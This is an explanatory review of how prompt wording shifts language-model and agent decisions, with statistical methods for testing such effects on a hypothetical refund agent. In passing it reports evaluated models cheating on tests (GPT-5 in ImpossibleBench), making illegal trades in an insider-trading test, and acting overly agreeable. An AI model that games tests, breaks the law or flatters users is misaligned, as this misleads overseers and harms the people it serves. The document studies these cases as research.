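Writers on prompting often recommend positive phrasing. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), for example, suggests replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for a set number of short bullet points, and keeping "do not" for hard limits such as a ban on inventing citations. Less research supports this advice than its popularity suggests. Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word but leaves testing this to future work. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests replacing a ban with explicit steps for the desired alternative, but didn't test this either.

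Zhan and colleagues provide the best direct test of positive phrasing. A short positive instruction clearly beat "do not" and most forms of "avoid" for word counts and keywords, but it did worst for JSON. Positive phrasing therefore helps with some precise rules, though no experiment here shows that it helps with rules in general. For example, changing "do not be overly agreeable" to "be honest" would leave the rule just as hard to check.

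*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) adds some evidence from a working system that drafts bids for public contracts using an open model. The model kept opening its answers by restating the client's requirement. The team told it to write a first sentence, delete everything that came from the requirement, and start again if nothing specific remained. Answers judged satisfactory rose from 5 in 40 to 27 in 40. Prohibitions did worse. While the prompt banned a particular adjective, the adjective appeared 11 times, then 18, then 29 over successive attempts.

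Yu and colleagues also report that 25 of the 26 remaining faults were of two types that the prompt named, and conclude that naming a type of fault concentrates faults in that type. But the team had named those two types because they were the ones left, so the faults would have been concentrated there even if naming them had no effect. The growing use of the adjective is better evidence, although the team was changing other things at the same time.

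The more successful instructions all give the model something to do. The bid writer had a test to apply to its own sentence. The strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench, which almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks, told the model to stop and explain if a test was faulty. Both instructions did more than turn a "don't" into a "do", so neither case isolates the effect of positive phrasing.

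For the crockery shop, "don't be too generous with refunds" is a poor rule mainly because the records wouldn't show whether the agent had followed it. "If the photograph doesn't show the damage, ask for another before deciding" specifies an action the shop can count. Nepal and colleagues suggest similar rewrites for the career agent, such as at most one affirming clause per turn. They promise only that someone will notice when the agent breaks such rules, not that it will follow them more often. For challenges, which the agent almost never made under either prompt, they propose a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session.

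Some prohibitions can't be restated well as positive instructions, and some must never fail. Even where Rana's model had little tendency to use the forbidden word, it still did so in 5% of answers. If the shop must never issue a refund above £200, it should set the payment system to reject them, regardless of the prompt.

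## Why can a small edit have a large and repeatable effect?

A small edit can have a large effect when an agent's two options are nearly tied, because a slight push then changes its choice in many runs. The same push barely affects a decision where one option is far ahead. The effect recurs because the model computes the same probabilities, apart from rounding, each time it reads the same prompt. It is less clear why one phrasing pushes harder than another, and researchers have offered several explanations.

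### Close decisions and settled ones

Log-odds are a convenient measure of the push. If an agent approves a claim with probability p, the odds of approval are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a one-word choice between "approve" and "refuse", the log-odds of approval are the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse".

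| Rate before | Log-odds before | Rate after adding 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99.6% | 0.6 |

When the rate is p, a small shift d in log-odds changes it by about d × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

In the insider-trading test, changing the company's name raised Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trades from 43.0% to 88.3%, a tenfold increase in the odds. The wording may have increased the odds by as much in the models that never made the trade, but from a baseline too low for the effect to show.

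This arithmetic applies to one decision at a time. The crockery shop's 12% approval rate could mean that the agent approves each claim 12% of the time, or that it always approves a few claims and never approves the rest. A modest shift would change the average a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The shop needs the approval rate on each claim to know which decisions a rewording might change.

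Temperature changes the size of the effect. When the model chooses a one-word answer, the software divides the log-odds by the temperature before sampling, so an edit that shifts the log-odds by 1 at a temperature of 1 shifts them by 1.4 at 0.7 and by 5 at 0.2. At temperature 0, an edit that raises the model's probability of approving from 49% to 51% would raise the approval rate from 0% to 100%, except when rounding differences change the answer.

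Near-ties can't explain every large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took an action under one paraphrase and almost never under another, a gap of 99 percentage points. Even if the underlying rates were 3% and 97%, the odds of taking the action differed about a thousandfold. Unless a low temperature magnified a smaller difference, the model treated the two paraphrases as quite different instructions.

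The shift is sure to recur only while the model's weights and the prompt stay fixed. A new version of the model has different weights, so the shift may disappear or reverse.

### Do models behave this way?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether separate influences on a model add up in log-odds. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers typical of some character, such as a psychopath, and then asked whether it would make a new statement. They also shifted the model's internal activations towards the same character. A formula that added the two influences in log-odds predicted the model's answers on settings left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. As the examples accumulated, the probability of answering in character changed slowly at first, then abruptly around 50%, then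 slowly again. The experiment supports adding influences in log-odds, but it didn't test rewordings, so it doesn't show how much a rewording shifts the log-odds.

In a closer test, Wang, Yao and colleagues (*When Irrelevant Text Matters*, 2026) asked four small models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, the log-odds of "yes" with the extra sentence were about 0.55 times the original log-odds, minus 1.05. This rule explained 90% of the variation. Under this rule, a "yes" stayed a "yes" only if its original probability was above about 87% (log-odds of 1.9).

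In this rule, subtracting 1.05 pushes answers towards "no", and multiplying by 0.55 brings every answer closer to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that answers move closer to a tie because a model has a fixed total of attention to share across its input, so the extra sentence leaves less for the picture and the question.

The way the sentence was introduced could have a far larger effect than the sentence itself. On another benchmark, adding the unrelated sentence changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. When an extra line introduced the same sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image", 42.0% changed, almost all from "yes" to "no". The extra line gave the model misleading information, so adding it isn't a paraphrase. But operators often add similar lines to prompts, for example to introduce a customer's history.

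Answers near a tie changed most often in this experiment, and other studies report the same pattern. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on slightly altered French questions. Correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions where the model's top two options had been closest. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 questions. New instructions that put accuracy first changed the winner mostly where the judge had only a weak preference.

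Yorke also reran the original instructions unchanged. The result changed in 43.4% of the cases that a separate run had scored as ties, but in only about 5% of the clearest ones. Close decisions are therefore more likely to flip even when nobody edits the prompt, so a single flip can't show that the wording caused it. Although the temperature was 0 throughout, reruns disagreed in 17.7% to 21.2% of cases when the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, and in 2.0% to 7.0% when it didn't. A long answer gives small rounding differences many more chances to change a word.

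### What the training text may explain

The best-known explanation for why wording has a systematic effect is that models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, so they should do better with wordings, tasks and answers that are common in that text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) developed this argument and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using tasks with a single correct answer, where it shouldn't matter how common the wording, task or answer is.

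One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 but failed with a shift of 12, which is no harder. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in internet text.

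The wording of a prompt is part of the model's input, and the input had a weaker effect than the answer or the task. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the 13-place shift, it got 21% of likely sentences right and 11% of unlikely ones. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence that unfamiliar phrasing causes errors than that unlikely answers or tasks do.

Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 decoded 47% of messages with the least likely answers and 92% of those with the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, until the researchers made the tasks harder.

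*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) tested the wording of the input more directly. It rewrote about 740 arithmetic word problems with more common words and with rarer ones, keeping only the sets that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. The more common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The gain on commonsense questions was only about two points.

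These gains fit the training-text explanation, but they could have other causes. Lu and colleagues couldn't see what the models had trained on, so they estimated how common a sentence was from public counts of single words. The rarer versions were also harder to read, by about two school grades. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applied 26 kinds of paraphrase to the prompts for 120 tasks. Some kinds still improved performance after the analysis allowed for a prompt's length, its variety of words and its closeness to training data, which suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

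Rare answers are a problem outside ciphers too. When Shimgekar and colleagues added stray words to questions, accuracy was lower on questions with rarer correct answers. Their analysis shows that models did worse on rare answers overall, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that such answers are especially vulnerable to stray words.

Later training can also change what a model learned from text. McCoy and colleagues left this stage out of their 2023 analysis, conjecturing that it matters less than next-word prediction because it is much shorter. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its models first learned from text about rules that sometimes change, such as whether a key or a hammer opens a chest. After the key failed once under a reliable rule, they gave the hammer a 22% chance, close to the ideal estimate. This figure fell to 10% after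 reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In one run, a model's probability of switching tools under a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points, although it had never tried the hammer under that rule during reinforcement learning.

Applying the training-text explanation to an agent's choices is still conjecture. The phrase "approve only if" may appear mostly in strict policies, and that may be why the crockery shop's agent refuses doubtful claims. This is plausible, but the experiments on familiar text measured whether models got answers right, not which of two acceptable actions an agent chose.

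### What happens inside the model

Another explanation is that a model represents two prompts with the same meaning more and more differently from layer to layer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared the lists of numbers that represent two such prompts at each layer. If h₀ and h₁ are the two lists and g measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in them, the log-probability of the next word can differ between the prompts by at most about g × |h₁ − h₀|. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance |h₁ − h₀| grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the limit on the log-probability difference grew with it.

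A high limit allows a large difference in the output but doesn't require one. Some of the growth may also occur only because the numbers tend to get larger in later layers. Liu and Chu also forced the two lists to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the model's sensitivity to wording. This is evidence that the difference between the lists contributes to the sensitivity, but it isn't surprising, since a model is less likely to answer two prompts differently when its internal state is the same for both. None of their models had more than 4 billion parameters.

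*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that asking Llama3-8B about the emotion in a story instead of its topic changed the model internally in largely the same way across three rewordings of the question. Both findings can hold if most of a prompt's internal effect survives a rewording, but the small part that doesn't is enough to decide a near-tie.

Even in a very simple task, it can be hard to explain how wording changes a model's answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B with five phrasings of a counting instruction for which the correct answer was 10. The model answered 14 to one phrasing, 8 to two and 10 to two. The researchers could also read the model's current count from its internal state just before a late layer. At that point, the count was 10 for the phrasing that led to the answer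 14, and 8 for one of the phrasings that led to the answer 10. They found no single mechanism that explained all five results.

### How an effect spreads through a run

A small edit can affect an agent's final decision indirectly, by changing what the agent writes early in the run. Suppose the refund agent starts each run by looking either for signs of damage, after which it approves 80% of claims, or for reasons to exclude the claim, after which it approves 10%. If a rewording raises the share of runs that start by looking for damage from 30% to 50%, approvals rise from 31% to 45%. In each run the agent may seem sure of its verdict, even though it could easily have started the other way.

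In AgentDiff, Zhang and Guo looked for this kind of spread by comparing edits to a question's wording with edits to its presentation, such as its layout or order. They tested 68 configurations, each combining a model, a set of questions and a way of running the agent. The questions covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics and facts scattered across several documents. For each edited question, they recorded whether the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original.

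A paraphrase usually alters more characters than a formatting change, so Zhang and Guo compared edits of similar size. Wording edits changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation edits, and the difference was positive in 64 of the 68 configurations. The median difference was 15.50 points, and the average excluding Qwen models was 11.10. Run-to-run variation should affect both kinds of edit about equally, so it probably explains little of the gap.

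The reliance on an AI judge is a weaker point, because a second model that reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with them only moderately. Based on the second model's decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations.

Zhang and Guo examined 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, a model they had kept out of the main comparison, to see where the runs diverged. The agent's first action usually stayed the same after a wording edit, so a tester who compared only first actions would have missed the later change in its reasoning. From the second step on, a wording edit left the reasoning less similar to the original than a presentation edit did, by 5.6 points at step two and about 9 points at steps three and four.

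This divergence doesn't explain the 19.69 points, because Qwen2.5-14B hardly showed the effect in its answers. Its gap was about one point on the questions where Zhang and Guo expected the effect, and less on the others. Some of the divergence may also be only a difference in vocabulary, since an agent may repeat a question's wording in its reasoning. In the main set of models, wording edits affected more of the later steps on school arithmetic, but not reliably on the other two sets of questions.

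The result is at most suggestive for an operator, because Zhang and Guo edited the question rather than the system prompt, and most of their models were small. They also counted changed answers without measuring the direction of the changes, so the gap is evidence of inconsistency but not of a shift in one direction. Validation would have to test separately how such changes compound over a long task.

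### When the agent knows the word but doesn't act on it

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording in a simulated house described in text. An agent gets a goal, such as "put a book in sidetable", and has to search drawers and shelves for the object. The researchers rewrote each of 226 goals in 29 ways, changing how it named the objects, how it expressed the action, or both. Success rates fell by 21% to 52% relative to the original goals.

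Replacing object names with synonyms caused most of the drop in success, especially in agents trained by reinforcement learning on goals with fixed wording. One 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 95.8% of the time on the original goals. On the rewritten goals, it averaged 86.8% when the new text kept the object's name and added to it, as in "hardcover book", but only 12.1% when a synonym such as "novel" replaced the name. Most ways of rephrasing the action had little effect, except for questions and hints, such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book", which don't plainly ask for anything.

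The agents could usually interpret the synonyms. When given a list of every label in the house, the 7-billion-parameter models matched the synonym to the right label almost 80% of the time. During a task, the reinforcement-trained agents picked up the object at more than 90% of the steps where it was in view under its original name, but at only 20% to 56% of those where it was in view under a synonym.

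Some of that hesitation is reasonable. An agent told to find a novel can't be sure that a "book" is the right object while half the drawers are unopened. But it has to choose eventually, and these agents often never did. A program outside the agent helped by replacing the synonym with the closest label seen so far once a better match seemed unlikely. This raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success on goals with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6%.

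The shift has a predictable direction, since replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered success for nearly every model, most sharply for those trained on fixed wording. A few of the synonyms were unfair, such as "cackleberry" for an egg, but human reviewers found that about 97% of a sample of the rewritten goals kept their meaning. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, and the edits were to the user's goal rather than the system prompt. The crockery shop would still be wise to use the same words in its prompt as in its tools and records, so that the agent doesn't have to infer that "reimburse" and "issue_refund" mean the same thing.

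### What would separate the explanations

The training-text explanation predicts that a phrase will push an agent towards whatever usually accompanied it in training. Researchers could test this by training two groups of models from scratch, with "approve only if" mostly preceding refusals in one group's text and approvals in the other's. If the groups later decided doubtful claims in opposite ways, the training text would be the cause. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* shows that researchers can control what models learn from text in this way, though with changing rules rather than paraphrases.

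Liu and Chu's explanation predicts how large a shift could be, but not its direction. If it is right, two equally common phrasings should still produce different answers when the model's internal representations of them are very different. If the shift comes from familiarity instead, most of the difference in answers should disappear when the phrasings are equally common.

Another possible explanation is that the phrasings mean different things. To check this, the shop could give its 30 borderline claims to two groups of staff, one working from each version of the rule. If the groups' decisions differed in the same direction as the agent's, the agent would be reading the rule much as people do.

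To test whether a prompt edit affects an agent's decision through its early steps, a tester could copy the early steps of a run under one version of the prompt into a run under the other version. If the agent then makes the decision typical of the first version, the copied steps carried the effect. If it makes the decision typical of the second, the prompt's wording is still affecting the later steps.

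None of the studies above ran these tests on an agent's system prompt. Simple features of the wording are unlikely to explain why a small edit can have a large effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* classified 50 prompts for AI judges by six features, including length, choice of verb and whether the prompt gave the judge a role. None of the six predicted how closely different models' scores agreed.

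## How is a wording effect detected and separated from chance?

To detect a wording effect, a tester runs the agent many times on the same cases under each wording, then checks whether the decision rates differ by more than reruns of one wording do. The arithmetic is short. Most mistakes come from the design of the test, such as rewrites that change the instruction, too few distinct cases, or a search through so many wordings that one was bound to stand out. A sound test has six steps:

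1. Choose one decision and settle how software will read it from the agent's record.
2. Write the variants, and have people check that they give the same instruction.
3. Run the original wording repeatedly to measure run-to-run variation.
4. Run every wording on the same cases, alternating between wordings and balancing the order of any options.
5. Compare the decision rates, allowing for the number of distinct cases and the number of variants.
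6. Repeat the comparison on fresh cases.

### Choosing the decision and checking the variants

How a tester reads a model's decisions can create an effect that isn't there. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) compared the moves language models stated in their reasoning with the moves they made in Texas Hold'em poker. When software searched free text for phrases such as "should raise", the two seemed to conflict in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When the models had to state the move on a labelled line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The software often picked the wrong move when the reasoning mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

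The crockery shop avoids this problem if it counts refunds in its payment system. It should also count runs that end without a decision, because these may be more common under one wording. DeepSeek-Reasoner, another of Wang's players, left the labelled line out of 38% of its responses.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that generates prompt variants by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering the instructions, adding irrelevant text or deleting an instruction. A synonym or a new order shouldn't change a good agent's behaviour, but a deletion should. A deletion is therefore useful for checking that the test can detect a change, as well as for ablation. If the shop removes its rule about damage and the approval rate doesn't change, its 30 claims probably can't reveal the effect of a rewording either.

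To check whether two wordings are equivalent, a reviewer can look for a case that one settles and the other leaves open. "Approve a refund only if the item arrived damaged" and "Refuse a refund if the item did not arrive damaged" pass this check. Both forbid refunds for undamaged items, and neither requires a refund for a damaged one. The shop's third wording, "Refund items that arrived damaged and no others", fails because it requires refunds for damaged items. Comparing it with either of the other two would test a change of policy as well as a change of wording. The reviewer shouldn't know how the agent responded to each variant, or they may find fault only with those that gave awkward results.

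### How much the agent varies by itself

Yagubyan's study of tool-calling agents is a good example to follow for the third step because only the models' output could vary between runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request. Each agent attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, with the same system prompt and a temperature of 1.0.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one run's list of tools into the other's. Yagubyan then divided this count by the length of the longer list and subtracted the result from 1 to get the similarity. Suppose one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another also searches the inbox in between. The lists differ by one insertion and the longer has three entries, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For the tools' arguments, Yagubyan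 measured the share of values that two runs had in common.

Runs shared 72% of their arguments on clearly specified tasks but only 52% on ambiguous ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." A baseline from easy claims would therefore understate how much the refund agent varies on borderline ones. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, so comparing the text of replies would make nearly every agent look unstable. Ten runs gave only a rough measure of consistency on each task, and Yagubyan recommends at least 30.

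For a yes-or-no decision, the baseline follows from the decision rate. If an agent approves a claim with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 21% at an approval rate of 12% and 43% at 31%. A run at one rate and a run at the other disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), or about 36%. The two baselines average 32%, so counting changed decisions would show an effect of only about four percentage points, even though the rates differ by 19. The excess over the average baseline is always (p₁ − p₂)². A tester who can repeat runs should therefore compare rates, which show a modest effect much more clearly.

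The baseline also has to be recent, because an unchanged prompt can give a very different rate later, as it did in the *Read and Ignore* pilot. Alternating between wordings exposes both to the same changes in the provider's service. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store replies to identical requests, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. If the agent chooses from a list of tools, the shop should reverse the list in half of the runs under each wording.

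### Is a 19-point gap more than chance?

The refund agent approved 36 of 300 runs (12%) under "approve only if" and 93 of 300 (31%) under "refuse if not". If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical chance error, is

√(0.12 × 0.88/300 + 0.31 × 0.69/300) = 0.033,

or 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 13 to 25 points.

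A tester can answer the same question with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if wording made no difference. There were 129 approvals in total, so the expected number for each wording is 64.5. For each of the four counts (approvals and refusals under each wording), the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The four results add up to 32.1. Chance alone would produce a total that large less than once in ten million tests.

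That total measures the strength of the evidence, so it grows with the number of runs even if the effect stays the same. Cramér's V corrects for this. With two possible decisions, you divide chi-squared by the total number of runs and take the square root, which here gives √(32.1/600) = 0.23. With 30,000 runs per wording and the same rates, chi-squared would be about 3,200 and V would still be 0.23. Changing the company's name had an effect of about this size in the insider-trading test.

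The number of runs a test needs depends mostly on the smallest effect worth finding. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the runs per wording:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real shift in a direction predicted beforehand. Detecting a rise from 12% to 31% takes about 76 independent runs per wording, while a rise from 12% to 17% takes about 850.

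### When 300 runs come from only 30 claims

The shop's runs were not fully independent, because it ran each of 30 claims ten times. A standard error of 3.3 points is reasonable, and perhaps too large, for the wording's effect on those 30 claims alone. To estimate the effect on next year's claims, the shop also has to account for chance in which claims it picked.

Repeated runs on one claim multiply the variance of a decision rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per claim and ρ is the correlation between those runs. The variance is unchanged if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, the agent decides each claim the same way every time, so 300 runs on 30 claims give no more information than one run per claim. The standard error of the difference is then 10.3 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 39, so the wording might have no effect.

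That calculation treats the two wordings as if the shop had tried them on different claims. A paired test instead measures the change in approvals on each claim, so a claim that the agent tends to approve under either wording adds no noise. Approvals rose by 57. Suppose five claims went from no approvals to ten, a sixth from none to seven, and the other 24 didn't change. The average rise is still 19 points. Its standard error, calculated from the 30 individual changes, is 7.1 points, and the interval runs from about 4 to 34.

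McNemar's test simplifies this by counting only the cases where the decision changed. The majority decision changed from refusal to approval on six claims, and from approval to refusal on none. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all six changes being in the same direction would be 1 in 32. This is reasonable evidence that the effect extends to other claims, but far weaker than a probability of one in ten million.

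More runs on the same 30 claims would hardly help. Suppose the shop instead ran 300 different claims once under each wording, and 57 changed from refusal to approval with none changing back. The standard error would be 2.3 points for the same number of runs. But a single run per wording can't show whether the wording or run-to-run variation changed a particular decision, so the shop should run at least some of the claims twice under each wording.

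Published tests sometimes have the same weakness. Wang found that the choice among four system prompts affected how often Claude Haiku 4.5 made the recommended poker move, with a p-value of 0.04. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Wang calls this result only suggestive because decisions in the same hand share cards and opponents.

### Why more variants give a wider spread

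The spread across a set of wordings can only stay the same or grow as a tester adds more, because a new wording can set a new high or low but can't remove an old one. Chance alone causes some of this growth. The table shows the average spread expected if every wording had an underlying approval rate of 20% and the runs were independent.

| Number of wordings | Expected spread, 300 runs each | Expected spread, 30 runs each |
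|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 5 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 22 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 37 points |

In this example the wording has no effect, so even a spread as large as 37 points is due to chance. Spreads from two tests are comparable only if the tests used similar numbers of wordings and runs. The standard deviation of the rates is a steadier measure because it doesn't keep growing with the number of wordings. A tester can also subtract the part due to chance. If the rates for ten wordings had a standard deviation of 5.0 points and the chance error of each rate was 2.3 points, the wordings would account for √(5.0² − 2.3²), or about 4.4 points.

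Comparing each variant with the original creates a similar problem, because false alarms accumulate across tests. When there is no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj's tool applies, keeps that chance at 5% or below. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The next is compared with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, the tester treats that variant's effect, and those of all variants with larger p-values, as unproven.

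Correcting for multiple tests can change a study's conclusions. *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination* (Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of four models from 2023 and 2024 on questions from three reasoning tasks and on GPT-4's rewordings of those questions. Five of the 12 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and the smallest three were 0.00004, 0.001 and 0.007. With 12 tests, the Holm–Bonferroni limits for these three are 0.0042, 0.0045 and 0.005, so only the first two effects remain significant. With the reworded questions, Claude 3's score rose on logical deduction and GPT-3.5's score fell on questions about sport.

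A correction guards against false alarms, but it doesn't keep the measured shifts from being exaggerated. The largest one is probably partly due to chance and will usually shrink in a second test. The shop should therefore rerun the original and the most extreme variants on new claims, because repeating the test on the same 30 claims ruled out chance differences between runs but not the possibility that the shift came from the choice of claims.

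### Estimating the effect of many wordings cheaply

Running 100 wordings on every case takes many runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, a method that needs fewer runs for benchmark questions. A tester runs a small share of the possible pairs of wording and question, chosen so that all wordings come up about equally often, and so do all questions. The simplest version assumes that the log-odds of a right answer are θᵢ − βⱼ, where θᵢ measures how well wording i works and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. The tester fits these values to the pairs that were run, then uses them to estimate the results for the rest.

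The team tried this on MMLU with 15 open models of the time. It estimated how scores varied across 100 prompt templates, using about as much compute as two ordinary evaluations with one template each. Most models' best and worst templates differed by around 10 points within a subject, but by much less when the team averaged over all 57 subjects. The method also works for AI judges. When the team varied the instructions to a GPT-4o-mini judge in 100 ways, the ranking of the four models it judged changed under 36% of the templates.

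The shop could use the same method for approvals instead of right answers. With 100 wordings and 30 claims, there are 3,000 pairs. Running 300 of them, spread evenly, would test each wording on three claims and each claim under ten wordings.

The estimates are most accurate for a typical wording. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the median score accurately from 200 answers, but they needed more for the highest and lowest scores, which an operator usually cares about most. The formula also assumes that a wording shifts every claim's log-odds by the same amount, but in Sadrieh's study much of a template's effect depended on the example. PromptEval could therefore give the shop a fair estimate of its average approval rate without showing which customers would get a different answer if the wording changed.

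### Testing for a direction

To test for a directional shift, a tester predicts its direction, makes the same kind of edit to many different prompts, and counts how often the prediction holds. Suppose the shop's developers think a sentence about fraud makes agents approve less. They could add such a sentence to 20 prompts for different tasks, such as refunds, warranties and travel expenses, and measure whether approvals fall in each. If the sentence had no consistent effect in either direction, each prompt would be like a coin toss, and approvals would fall in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time.

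Each prompt needs its own baseline runs. If all 20 comparisons shared one set of baseline runs, and that set had unusually many approvals by chance, most of the edits would appear to lower the approval rate. With separate baselines, random error pushes the number of apparent falls towards half of the comparisons, so it is more likely to hide a consistent direction than to create a false one. The developers should also report the average size of the shift, because 15 tiny falls and five large rises would match the prediction while raising approvals overall.

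The assertive sentence in a tool description shifted all ten models the same way. If each model's shift were a coin toss, all ten would match a prediction once in 1,024 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because models with similar training are likely to behave alike and all the tests used the same kind of task. In Yousefi and colleagues' 12 comparisons, by contrast, scores rose in five and fell in seven, which is about what chance would produce. Their rewrites mixed many kinds of edit, though, so edits with opposite effects may have cancelled out.

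### When errors all lean one way

The direction of an agent's errors can also help explain them. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four things before each poker move: its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case the model gave its chance of winning as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, restated the rule correctly, and called. The rule required a raise, but the model had described its hand as having "marginal strength".

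Wang found 218 decisions in which the model made reasonable estimates but misapplied the rule to them. All but one were too cautious. Wang argues that if the model simply couldn't compare two numbers, it should have made bold errors about as often as cautious ones.

The argument has a gap because Wang doesn't report how often each kind of error was possible. Every error is cautious when the rule requires a raise, the boldest move, and bold when it requires a fold, the most cautious one. If the rule nearly always required a raise, even random errors would be mostly cautious. The shop could misread its agent's errors in the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 claims deserve a refund and the agent gets a random 10% of each kind wrong. It will refuse nine good claims and approve one bad one, even though it isn't biased towards refusal. The shop should compare the error rate on good claims with the rate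 on bad claims, which requires an answer key.

Two other results support Wang's conclusion better. First, when the model failed to raise as the rule required, the chance of winning was on average 0.19 above the threshold, whereas a model that struggled with numbers should fail mostly on close comparisons. Second, when Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The model could therefore compare the numbers in many of the cases where it had previously ignored the result. The tendency depends on the model, and DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions.

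### Metamorphic testing and its false alarms

Checking that two equivalent prompts lead to the same decisions is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still check that the program returns the same result for a number and its negative. This is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into four stages: choosing an input, transforming it, running the system on both versions, and checking whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

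Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the method with a tool called LLMorph, which ran 561,267 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and rating how positive a review was. The models' outputs violated the relations in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

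In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o was given a passage saying that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but after the paper's testing tool added some spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". The paper counts "unknown" as correct on the grounds that cirques form glaciers, not the reverse. But glaciers do carve cirques, so people might disagree about the best answer. The test doesn't depend on which answer is correct, because adding spaces shouldn't change the model's answer.

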